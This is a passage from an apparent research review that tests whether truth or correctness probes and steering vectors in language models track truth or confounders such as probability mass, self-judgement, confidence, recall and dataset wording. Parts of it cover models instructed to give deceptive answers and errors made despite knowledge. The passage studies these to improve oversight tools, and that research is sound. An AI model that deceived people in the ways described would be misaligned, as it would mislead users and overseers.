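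A probe that had learned only to prefer answers with little mass would choose rare answers, which are usually wrong on problems the model can solve. The Conflict probe's score therefore suggests it had also learned something closer to correctness. This inference would be weaker if many test problems had few wrong solutions to choose from.

An invented example shows how both results could occur. Suppose activations have one axis for correctness and another for mass. In an Align pair, the correct answer is at (1, 3) and the wrong one is at (−1, −3), so their difference is (2, 6). In a Conflict pair, they are at (1, −3) and (−1, 3), so their difference is (2, −6). These two directions are almost opposite (cosine similarity −0.8) but have the same correctness component. Their average is (2, 0), which lies along the correctness axis.

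Yu and colleagues found nearly opposite directions when they plotted the averages for their Align and Conflict pairs in two dimensions. In the example, such a result means that mass affects the activations more than correctness does, but correctness may still have some effect.

### Choosing correct answers after training only on wrong ones

Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on wrong answers. For each of 100 training questions, they took the wrong answers with the most and the least mass and trained the probe to score the first above the second. They then used the probe to choose among all four options in 1,165 ARC-Challenge questions. The table compares its accuracy with that of the text-probability baseline and of a probe trained on the same mass ordering, but with pairs that could include the correct answer.

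| Model | Baseline | Mass probe, any answers with a large gap | Mass probe, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

Removing correct answers from the training data lowered the probes' scores by at most 3.3 percentage points. The probes probably learned which answers the model favours, and on most of these questions the model favours the correct one. Probes trained only on wrong answers also beat the baseline on SafetyBench in all four models, by 5 to 15 points.

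This result is some of the strongest evidence against treating a probe's accuracy as proof that it has found a correctness direction, because the training data contained no contrast between correct and wrong answers. The comparison with the baseline is less impressive, because the baseline scores each answer without showing the model the other options, while the mass estimates come from prompts that list them all. A harder test would compare the probe with the model's own multiple-choice answers.

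The model may also have represented the wrong answers with more probability mass as more plausible. The probe may then have learned the degree to which the model represents an answer as true, which is different from both correctness and a tendency to produce certain replies.

### A steering vector that favours the wrong answer

If a vector built from correct and wrong answers represents correctness, adding it should favour the correct answer, whichever answer the model preferred before. Yu and colleagues instead predicted that a push toward higher probability mass would give the larger boost to the answer that already had more.

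They tested this in Gemma-3-4B by averaging the activation differences between correct and wrong answers. They added this average vector to the activations from the word "Answer:" onwards and measured the change in the average log-probability of each answer's tokens. Before they added the vector, the model gave more probability to the correct answer on half of the test questions and to the wrong answer on the other half.

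On both BBQ and SafetyBench, the same vector gave the larger boost to whichever answer the model already favored, whether correct or wrong. Someone who tested it only on questions the model usually answers correctly would conclude that it promotes correctness.

The vector came only from questions on which the correct answer had more mass, so it combined correctness with mass from the start, like (2, 6) in the example. The experiment shows that such a vector can act mainly through mass, but not that a vector averaged over equal numbers of Align and Conflict pairs would do the same.

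Mass also affected the strength of steering. Source questions with larger mass gaps produced difference vectors that were longer and pointed in more similar directions, so their average was longer. These longer averages had stronger effects, but much of the difference in effect disappeared when Yu and colleagues gave the vectors equal lengths. A researcher who compares steering vectors without matching their lengths could therefore mistake a larger mass gap in the source data for a better direction.

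### Wrong answers that the model endorses

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used a similar design, but replaced mass with the model's own judgement of its answer. After a model had answered a question, Lu asked it whether it believed the answer was correct and kept only the cases with a clear verdict, meaning a probability of "yes" of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. This gives four groups:

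| | The model endorses the answer | The model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | A | B |
| The answer is wrong | C | D |

If the direction tracks correctness, it should score correct answers that the model judges wrong (B) above wrong answers that the model judges correct (C). If it tracks the model's own judgement, the order should reverse. Lu recorded activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it, so the direction could not reflect the word "yes" or "no".

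Using the average activation of each group, the two directions are

correctness = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

self-judgement = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

The two directions sum to A − D, so a researcher whose data contain mostly endorsed correct answers and rejected wrong ones will find a mixture of both.

Lu calculated a self-judgement direction and a correctness direction from mathematics problems and from questions about film actors, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. Lu then tested each direction on the other subject, using only wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected. The self-judgement direction ranked endorsed answers above rejected ones more often than chance in all eight tests. The correctness direction ranked correct answers above wrong ones less often than chance in all eight. An ordinary difference of means, calculated without using the judgements,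 also tended to rank endorsed answers higher in all eight.

These results held after Lu adjusted for the answers' average log-probability and length, so the self-judgement signal is not just the probability of the answer's wording. But Lu tested an unusual set of answers, using only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly within eight attempts, and for which it gave a clear verdict on both answers. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a correctness probe would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

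### Stated confidence has a direction of its own

A direction for correctness could also be a direction for the model's stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

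A low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself, as Ying and colleagues showed for truth probes. Steering provides better evidence that the stated-confidence direction affects what the model says. In Llama-3.1-8B, going from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering raised average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%.

The relation between confidence and accuracy also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated a direction for each as a difference in means. When the model only rated its confidence, their cosine similarity reached 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

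This evidence doesn't separate correctness from the probability the model assigns to an answer, because the accuracy label was the fraction of 50 sampled answers that were correct. That fraction estimates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its willingness to give an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a later, separate prompt, it chose between giving its answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average across eight models and several conditions. In models that don't write out their reasoning first, the probability of the chosen answer option predicted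 the choice and correctness about equally well.

Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activation just after its answer, before any mention of the option to abstain. One predicted whether the answer was correct, and the other whether the model would later abstain. The correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.66 and the abstention probe 0.94. At the layer where abstention was easiest to predict, the two probes' directions were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.01.

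Kumaran argues that a shared internal state underlies both the model's stated confidence and its choice to answer or abstain, rather than the stated rating causing the choice. To test whether a direction extracted from that state affects the choice, Kumaran subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence, then removed the part shared with a similar vector for token probability. Steering toward low confidence along the remaining direction made the model abstain more often. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained. Steering can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers by making a model more cautious, without making it better at telling true from false.

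### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

Most experiments measure each answer only once. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a correctness probe on models' first answers, froze it, and applied it again after the user had replied. If a model repeats a wrong answer when the user merely asks again, the answer is no truer than before, so a truth probe's score should not rise.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by an average of 0.38 for the 81 wrong trivia answers that the model kept. It also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model persists with. The rise on repeated wrong answers is the informative result, because a truth probe's score should also rise when a correct answer replaces a wrong one.

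The first of these figures comes from questions the probe had trained on. On new questions the increase was 0.32, and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did not reproduce it, so a general shift between first and second replies is an unlikely explanation. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller increase of 0.20, but the pattern did not hold on new questions in the other four models Tran tested this way. The result is therefore evidence only about particular models and probes.

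Other measures of confidence changed differently in the same conversations. When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the likelihood it assigned to the wording of its answer rose by 0.14 and the probe's score rose by 0.15. P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, barely changed. A study that measures confidence in only one of these ways can't rule out the others as confounders.

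### Errors among confident answers

If a probe measured only confidence, it could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the model was equally confident in. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, came close to testing this with calculation questions about company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. In FinQA, the larger of the two datasets, 15 to 23% of these confident answers were wrong.

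The table shows how well different signals separated correct from wrong answers within this group. The confidence signals were P(True) and three measures based on token probabilities.

| Model | Best single confidence signal, AUROC | Probe before the answer, AUROC | Probe over the answer, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

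The probes also beat a classifier trained on all four confidence signals, by 0.11 to 0.16. They were especially useful for calculation mistakes and answers with the wrong sign. After Wang removed the linear effect of every confidence measure, the probes' scores still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38, so they contain information that the usual confidence measures don't capture.

That information may be about the question rather than whether the particular answer is true. Most of the advantage was already present before the model had written anything, when a probe can only detect questions that the model is likely to get wrong. Letting the probe read the answer as well added about 0.04 in two models and almost nothing in Llama-3.1-8B.

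Answers that match all eight new samples can still differ somewhat in mass. If each new sample had a 90% chance of giving the original answer, all eight would still agree 43% of the time. Wang also found that a probe trained on a randomly initialised model reached an AUROC of about 0.63 across all answers by using surface features of the text, which is a more realistic floor than 0.5.

The probes' advantage also shrank to 0.05 or 0.06 among less confident answers on FinQA, and on the second dataset, TAT-QA, the combined confidence signals did better than the probes. Probes trained on one dataset lost 0.07 to 0.16 when tested on the other, where they usually did worse than the confidence signals. What these probes add to confidence therefore doesn't seem to be a general truth signal.

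Other experiments also suggest that the gain depends on the kind of error. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that probes did far better than P(True) and a measure of disagreement among sampled answers on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, but only matched them on standard questions. A model can repeat a misconception with great confidence, in which case measures based on its output give little sign of the error. However, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled answers from TruthfulQA, and probes trained on a single dataset performed close to chance on others.

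In Kumaran's experiment, the correctness probe did about as well as stated confidence and option probabilities combined, so it added little to them. By contrast, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that a probe trained to predict the model's yes-or-no check of its own answer improved predictions of whether a second answer would be correct. The baseline already included stated confidence, the check's result, the answer's average log-probability and an estimate of how reliably the model could recall the fact. Adding the probe raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934.

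### Belief comes in degrees

One reply to this evidence is that a measure of belief should correlate with confidence. If a model gives 95% credence to one true statement and 60% to another, the first should score higher. On this view, the label "truthfulness" is in doubt only if the score depends on confidence when truth is held fixed.

The reply is right about correlation, but its test suits a direction for truth better than a direction for belief. The table gives the ideal scores for five statements if a direction tracks truth, the model's degree of belief that the statement is true, or the model's confidence in its verdict, whether it judges the statement true or false.

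| Statement | Truth | Degree of belief | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the model is nearly sure it is true | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| True, and the model leans towards true | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| False, and the model leans towards false | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| False, and the model is nearly sure it is false | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| False, but the model is nearly sure it is true | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

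A perfect belief direction would fail the proposed test because it gives the first two statements different scores even though both are true. Distinguishing belief from confidence in the verdict requires false statements, like those in the third and fourth rows. As the model becomes surer that a statement is false, its belief score should fall while its confidence score rises.

The model's own answers are a poor test of whether the direction tracks confidence in the answer or belief that a statement is true. A model usually endorses what it has just said, so being more confident in its answer is the same as believing it more strongly. Statements that the model rejects are more informative, which makes Lu's groups B and D valuable.

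On this account, Lu's results are evidence against calling the direction "correctness" but not against calling it "belief", because a belief direction should score a wrong answer that the model believes above a correct answer that it rejects. The same applies to probes that choose the answer with the most probability mass, provided that mass reflects belief. The steering reversal could also fit this account, because strengthening what a model already believes would strengthen its mistaken beliefs too.

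But the probability mass a model puts on an answer can differ from its belief that the answer is correct. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) asked models to rate both how likely their answers were to be correct and how firmly they could defend them. On one set of two-option questions, instructing Qwen3-32B to answer falsely lowered its reported belief by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for the false answer to be persuasive could raise the rating for how firmly a model could defend it. The models still reported low belief in their deceptive answers when they saw them again without the original instruction.

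These ratings are self-reports, so Keeling and Street's doubt about whether such methods measure credence applies to them too. But they give a reason not to equate belief with probability mass, because an instruction to lie can make an answer likely without making the model rate it as true. If a direction tracks belief rather than mass, its score for a statement should stay the same when such an instruction changes the statement's mass.

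## Is the direction a sign that the model is recalling stored knowledge?

A language model asked about a famous person can often recall facts it memorised in training. If the person is obscure, the model may have no facts to recall and may make a plausible guess instead. Recalled answers are right more often than guesses, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers might detect only that the model is recalling something. Such a probe would miss errors the model makes by recalling the wrong thing.

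### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They found three steps:

1. In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the activation at the subject's last token. Most of this information comes from the MLP sublayers, which process each token separately.
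2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the subject's activation.

To see what the subject's activation contained, they converted it into a ranking of tokens, as the model does with its final activation. In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. They also blocked the last token from attending to the subject for a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%.

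Geva and colleagues studied only correct predictions. The details of factual recall also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen models rely more on attention than on MLP sublayers for factual associations.

A truth direction could depend on recall. When Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model reads a subject and an attribute, it adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts one for the attribute it has just read. As an invented example, suppose the vector for Paris is (1, 0, 0), the vector for Rome is (0, 1, 0), and the activation also contains a constant (0, 0, 1).

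| Statement | Recalled minus stated, plus the constant | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| France's capital is Paris | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| France's capital is Rome | (1, −1, 1) | (0.58, −0.58, 0.58) |
| Italy's capital is Paris | (−1, 1, 1) | (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

Before scaling, the true statement lies halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from both. Language models routinely rescale their activations. After rescaling, the third number is 1 for the true statement and 0.58 for the false ones, so the third dimension is now a truth direction. Real models may use other mechanisms.

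A direction of this kind measures whether a statement matches what the model has memorised. If the model has memorised a falsehood, that falsehood will score as true. When the model answers from recall, the attribute it states matches the one it recalled, whether or not the answer is right.

### Errors that use the same recall process

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. In their example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in the training text. A model could use this association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They count the first answer as correct, but the second is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. (Obama taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the argument doesn't depend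 on this.) A model that knows nothing about a Brenda Johnston might instead guess that she was born in Portland.

A hallucination is a plausible but false output. Cheang and colleagues call the false Chicago answer an associated hallucination because a learned association with the subject produces it. They call the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination.

They gave two models 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much each model's next-token probabilities shifted, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. They classed an error as associated if its shift was larger than the average shift for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

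| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's. They occur mostly with well-known people. For people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For people with the least-viewed pages, the figures were 5%, 1% and 94%.

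Cheang and colleagues then tested how well different signals separate correct answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| Signal | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention from the last token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
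| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Views of the subject's Wikipedia page | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last-token probe showed a similar gap in Mistral, with scores of 0.63 and 0.92.

They also fine-tuned each model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and answer those it had answered correctly. Llama refused 82% of new questions of the same type after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors. The version trained on unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those Llama had originally answered correctly, so it barely distinguished between these two groups.

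### How much follows from the labels?

Cheang and colleagues find that attention from the subject affects associated errors as strongly as it affects correct answers. They acknowledge that this is expected, because they defined associated errors by the effect of blocking that attention. As independent evidence, they point out that corrupting the activations at the subject's tokens or at the last token also affects both groups similarly. But corrupting the subject's activations damages the same information that the blocked attention would have carried, so an answer that is sensitive to one intervention is likely to be sensitive to the other.

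The threshold also makes the groups uneven, because the associated group contains only errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, while the correct group contains answers with any level of dependence. Suppose four correct answers have shifts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. An error with a shift of 0.45 would count as unassociated, even though it depends on the subject more than two of the four correct answers do.

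The labels may also partly sort errors by confidence, since blocking attention can change a sharply peaked distribution more than a spread-out one. The associated errors did have peaked distributions like those of the correct answers, which may help explain why the answer's probability could not separate the two groups.

The detection scores are more informative than the attention finding because comparing correct answers with associated errors holds recall roughly fixed while truth varies. A good truth direction should still separate these groups. The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is too low for a reliable detector, but its 95% confidence interval (0.66 to 0.72) is entirely above chance. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about correctness beyond whether the model is using an association. Some of that information could be about the type of question, for example if the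 model is right more often about birth dates than about mothers.

The high probe scores for unassociated errors may largely reflect how famous the person is. Page views alone reach an AUROC of 0.87 without any access to the model, compared with 0.93 for a probe.

A sharper test would compare associated errors with correct answers that depend only weakly on the subject. The errors should score higher if the direction tracks recall, and lower if it tracks truth. Some correct answers must shift less than the average correct answer, so the existing data already contain both groups.

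### Should a measure of belief miss sincere errors?

If a model believes that Obama was born in Chicago, then answering "Chicago" is a sincere error, and a measure of belief should score it as highly as a correct answer. Cheang and colleagues' result would then be much stronger evidence against calling a direction "truth" than against calling it "honesty".

Some researchers treat honesty and truthfulness separately. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) gives each model one score for honesty and another for how well its beliefs match the facts. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide under certain conditions.

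Herrmann and Levinstein treat accuracy on settled facts as only the first stage of validating a belief measure, with the extension to false beliefs coming later. A measure that passes the first stage will look like a truth detector until researchers test it on the model's mistakes.

The reply needs independent evidence that the model believes its associated errors. Without that evidence, any missed error could be explained away as a sincere belief. A model may also associate Obama with Chicago without believing he was born there. For example, it might complete a sentence about his birthplace with "Chicago" but still pick Honolulu from a list.

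*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it is more likely to be making something up than to have learned a false belief. That would limit how widely the reply applies. Cheang and colleagues' counts are consistent with this hypothesis, since about five in six errors were unassociated. The associated errors may be different. When they sampled five answers to each prompt, the consistency of Llama's answers separated correct answers from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. The model therefore repeats associated errors nearly as reliably as correct answers, as it would if it believed them. But all five samples came from the same prompt, so they don't show whether these errors persist when the question is reworded, as a belief should.

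Even if the associated errors are sincere, the experiment doesn't show that the probes measure honesty. None of the prompts gave the model a reason to lie, and a direction for recall would produce the same pattern of scores as a direction for belief.

### Errors despite knowledge

Errors on questions that the model can demonstrably answer are harder to explain as sincere mistakes. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected such errors from three models in *HACK*. They asked each question six times and counted the model as knowing the answer if it was right every time, and as lacking the knowledge if it was wrong every time. Llama-3.1-8B was right every time on 66% of TriviaQA questions and wrong every time on 31%.

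They then asked the questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, some gave it a persona, and one described a student who only needed to pass a test. The models incorrectly answered 4 to 6% of the TriviaQA questions they knew, and 7 to 14% of those from Natural Questions. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox".

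Simhi and colleagues call these "dishonest" hallucinations because the answer conflicts with the model's knowledge. They don't meet the definition of honesty, but they look more like slips than attempts to mislead. A direction for truth and a direction for belief should both give "Arctic fox" a low score, but a direction that detects only whether the model has stored knowledge about the subject would not necessarily do so.

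They trained linear probes to separate these errors from correct answers. In Llama on TriviaQA, a probe trained with one kind of introduction did less than 5% worse on the other kinds than probes trained on them. Different introductions caused errors on partly different questions, so the transfer suggests a common signal. This is evidence that activations can reveal more than whether the model has the relevant knowledge. But the probes learned from labelled errors of this type, so the result doesn't show that a direction learned from city statements would detect such errors.

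Low confidence doesn't fully explain the signal either. Of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge, 9 to 43% had high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Methods that rely on certainty caught these high-certainty errors much less often than errors in general, while an ordinary linear probe performed only slightly worse on them.

Simhi and colleagues also checked their categories with steering. They added the difference of means between correct answers and errors to 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21% of errors despite knowledge and 5 to 7% of errors from missing knowledge. The gap supports their classification, because a vector averaged over many questions can't supply a particular missing fact.

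The steering result is weaker evidence that the vector represents truth. Each type of error had its own vector, so the two groups differed in both their vectors and their questions. Changing the introduction had been enough to turn a known answer into an error, so some answers might switch back after any sizeable disturbance. Even when the model had the right knowledge, steering left about four in five errors uncorrected.

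Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found one way that available information can fail to reach the output. In models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers when the model was about to write something else. They counted the answer as readable if its token scored higher than the tokens of other answers to the same type of question. In a substantial fraction of failures, the correct answer was readable by three different methods, but a competing token scored higher at the final layer.

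Ruscio and Thompson then raised the correct token's support in the final activation to the level typical of successful answers. In most models, this made the correct first token the top prediction in most of the failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. They therefore distinguish between information that a probe can decode, information that an intervention can recover, and an answer that the model can generate. They also avoid calling decodable information "belief". A model that writes a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one is not necessarily lying.

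### Is there a truth signal for rare facts?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether better probes could find a truth signal for facts that appear rarely in training data. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that a universal truth representation covers all such facts. They argue that models have become more accurate mainly by storing more facts, and have improved less at identifying which facts they lack. They recommend using the model's uncertainty instead. A model with 60% confidence in an answer can express that uncertainty without any signal of whether the answer is true.

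Their evidence includes the poor transfer of truth probes and a review of confidence measures, which typically separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28%, and the share would become negligible only at 0.95 or above.

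Most of these figures describe confidence measures, so they don't set a limit on what a probe could find in the activations. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that models do represent truth and current methods are not yet good enough to extract it. They reply that this view requires a strong assumption about every rare fact, while usable confidence signals already exist.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the more optimistic view. It reports tests of 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. The rates at which models stored popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points, but the recall rates often differed by more than 25 points. When the models reasoned before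 answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

The definitions may exaggerate the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, both of which include the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. It counts as known only if the model passes all four questions asked without that text. Suppose the model passes each test or question independently with a probability of 0.95 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones. It would appear to store 99.8% of popular facts and 97.8% of rare ones, but to know only 81% and 52%. The difference between popular and rare facts would be 2 points for storage and 29 points for knowledge, even though the storage tests were no easier than the questions. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so this shows only that the definitions could contribute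 to the gap.

Yona is an author of both papers, and their claims are compatible. A model may have stored a rare fact but fail to activate it when it reads a short statement, so a truth probe would have nothing to detect. But Calderon and colleagues found that although models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, they could recognise both about equally well in multiple-choice tests. A model could therefore have a signal for judging statements about some facts that it can't recall unaided.

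Cheang and colleagues' detection scores can't settle the dispute, because most of the correct answers in their data concern fairly well-known people, while many of the unassociated errors concern obscure ones. Researchers would need to compare right and wrong answers about equally obscure subjects, then show that a probe provides information beyond the model's uncertainty. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that the second step requires a baseline combining several signals from the output, since a probe can detect errors well without adding anything to those signals.

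## Is the direction picking up answer style or accidents of the dataset?

People who write true and false answers for a dataset may word the two kinds differently without noticing. If the true answers begin with "No" more often, a probe can reach a high AUROC by learning that pattern. Unlike confidence and recall, which are properties of how the model processes a statement, this confounder comes from how people worded the dataset.

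### TruthfulQA and its shortcuts

Many well-known results about truthfulness directions depend on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model at the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for humans.

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, one correct answer appears among several wrong ones, many of which are paraphrases of each other. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that this can reveal the correct answer. For example, if two options are that a song is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. Picking the odd one out often works too. A decision tree combining the two tricks can in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. An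 implementation using a language model to apply the tricks reached 66.6%.

Both tricks require comparing the options, so they could inflate the score of a model that reads the whole list. A probe that scores one answer at a time can't use them.

TruthfulQA's developers responded in January 2025 with a version that pairs each correct answer with one wrong answer, chosen by hand to have a similar format and length where possible. Nearly all the models tested scored higher on the new version, which the developers took as a sign that models had not been exploiting the original version's longer answer lists. This is weak evidence, because guessing also scores higher with only two options.

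The repaired version still has a shortcut that a probe can use. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that 25% of its true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of its false ones. A score that detects only an opening negation would therefore have an AUROC of 0.595. If we compare a random true answer with a random false one, the true answer scores higher 23.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.94), the false one scores higher 4.5% of the time (0.06 × 0.75), and they tie in the remaining 72%, with each tie counted as half.

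Namjoo and colleagues used six such features, including the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the number of words. A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of answers correctly, with an AUROC of 0.715. Without the two negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones, which makes sense in a test about misconceptions, where the true answer is often that nothing happens.

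Other datasets have larger leaks. In HaluEval QA, which contrasts accurate and hallucinated answers, the hallucinated ones average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on this dataset.

All work on truthfulness directions that used TruthfulQA before 2025 used the original version. This includes the steering results from Li and colleagues and from Zou and colleagues, as well as Liu and colleagues' probe, which did well on TruthfulQA but barely beat guessing on other datasets. A probe that had learned TruthfulQA's style could show that gap. Repeating these experiments on the repaired version would not settle the question, because the imbalance in negations remains.

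### Reversing the style

To test whether probes learn these cues, Namjoo and colleagues first made a cleaner training set. They repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the style difference, then restored any pairs that did not increase it. This left 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the six features had an AUROC of only 0.528.

They then had a language model write 131 new pairs about similar misconceptions with the usual style reversed. The false answers are longer and contain negations and hedges, while the true ones are short positive assertions. They also had it write another 131 pairs on neutral topics, with instructions to write naturally and not to adjust negation, hedging or length. The table shows how often probes on six language models chose the true answer. The last row shows the results for a classifier that uses only the six features.

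| Model | Reversed style, trained on all pairs | Reversed style, trained on cleaned pairs | Natural style, trained on all pairs | Natural style, trained on cleaned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |
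| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 63.4% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 59.5% | 67.9% |

After training on all pairs, four of the six probes did worse than guessing on the reversed answers. Training on the cleaned set improved the results, and two probes reached 63.4%, so they seem to pick up some information about truth even with this control. The smaller size of the cleaned set doesn't explain the improvement, because training on 476 random pairs left Llama-3.2-3B at 24.2%. The other probes' results are harder to interpret, because with only 131 pairs a score must be about 59% to be distinguishable from guessing.

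The natural answers are a much weaker test, because six features that don't measure truth do about as well on them as the probes do.

These probes may also be unusually sensitive to style. Most truth probes read a single token at a middle layer, but these average the final layer's activations over all tokens, which could make individual words easy to detect. The experiment shows that a probe trained on TruthfulQA can learn style, but not how much style contributed to any earlier result. Researchers could test that directly by applying Klein's edit-based measures to answers reworded without changing their truth.

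### Searching for truth without labels

If labels bring in accidents of this kind, one remedy is to train a probe without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two activations is the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average of this loss over all questions:

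L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could keep this term small by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards the probe for making one of the probabilities small.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
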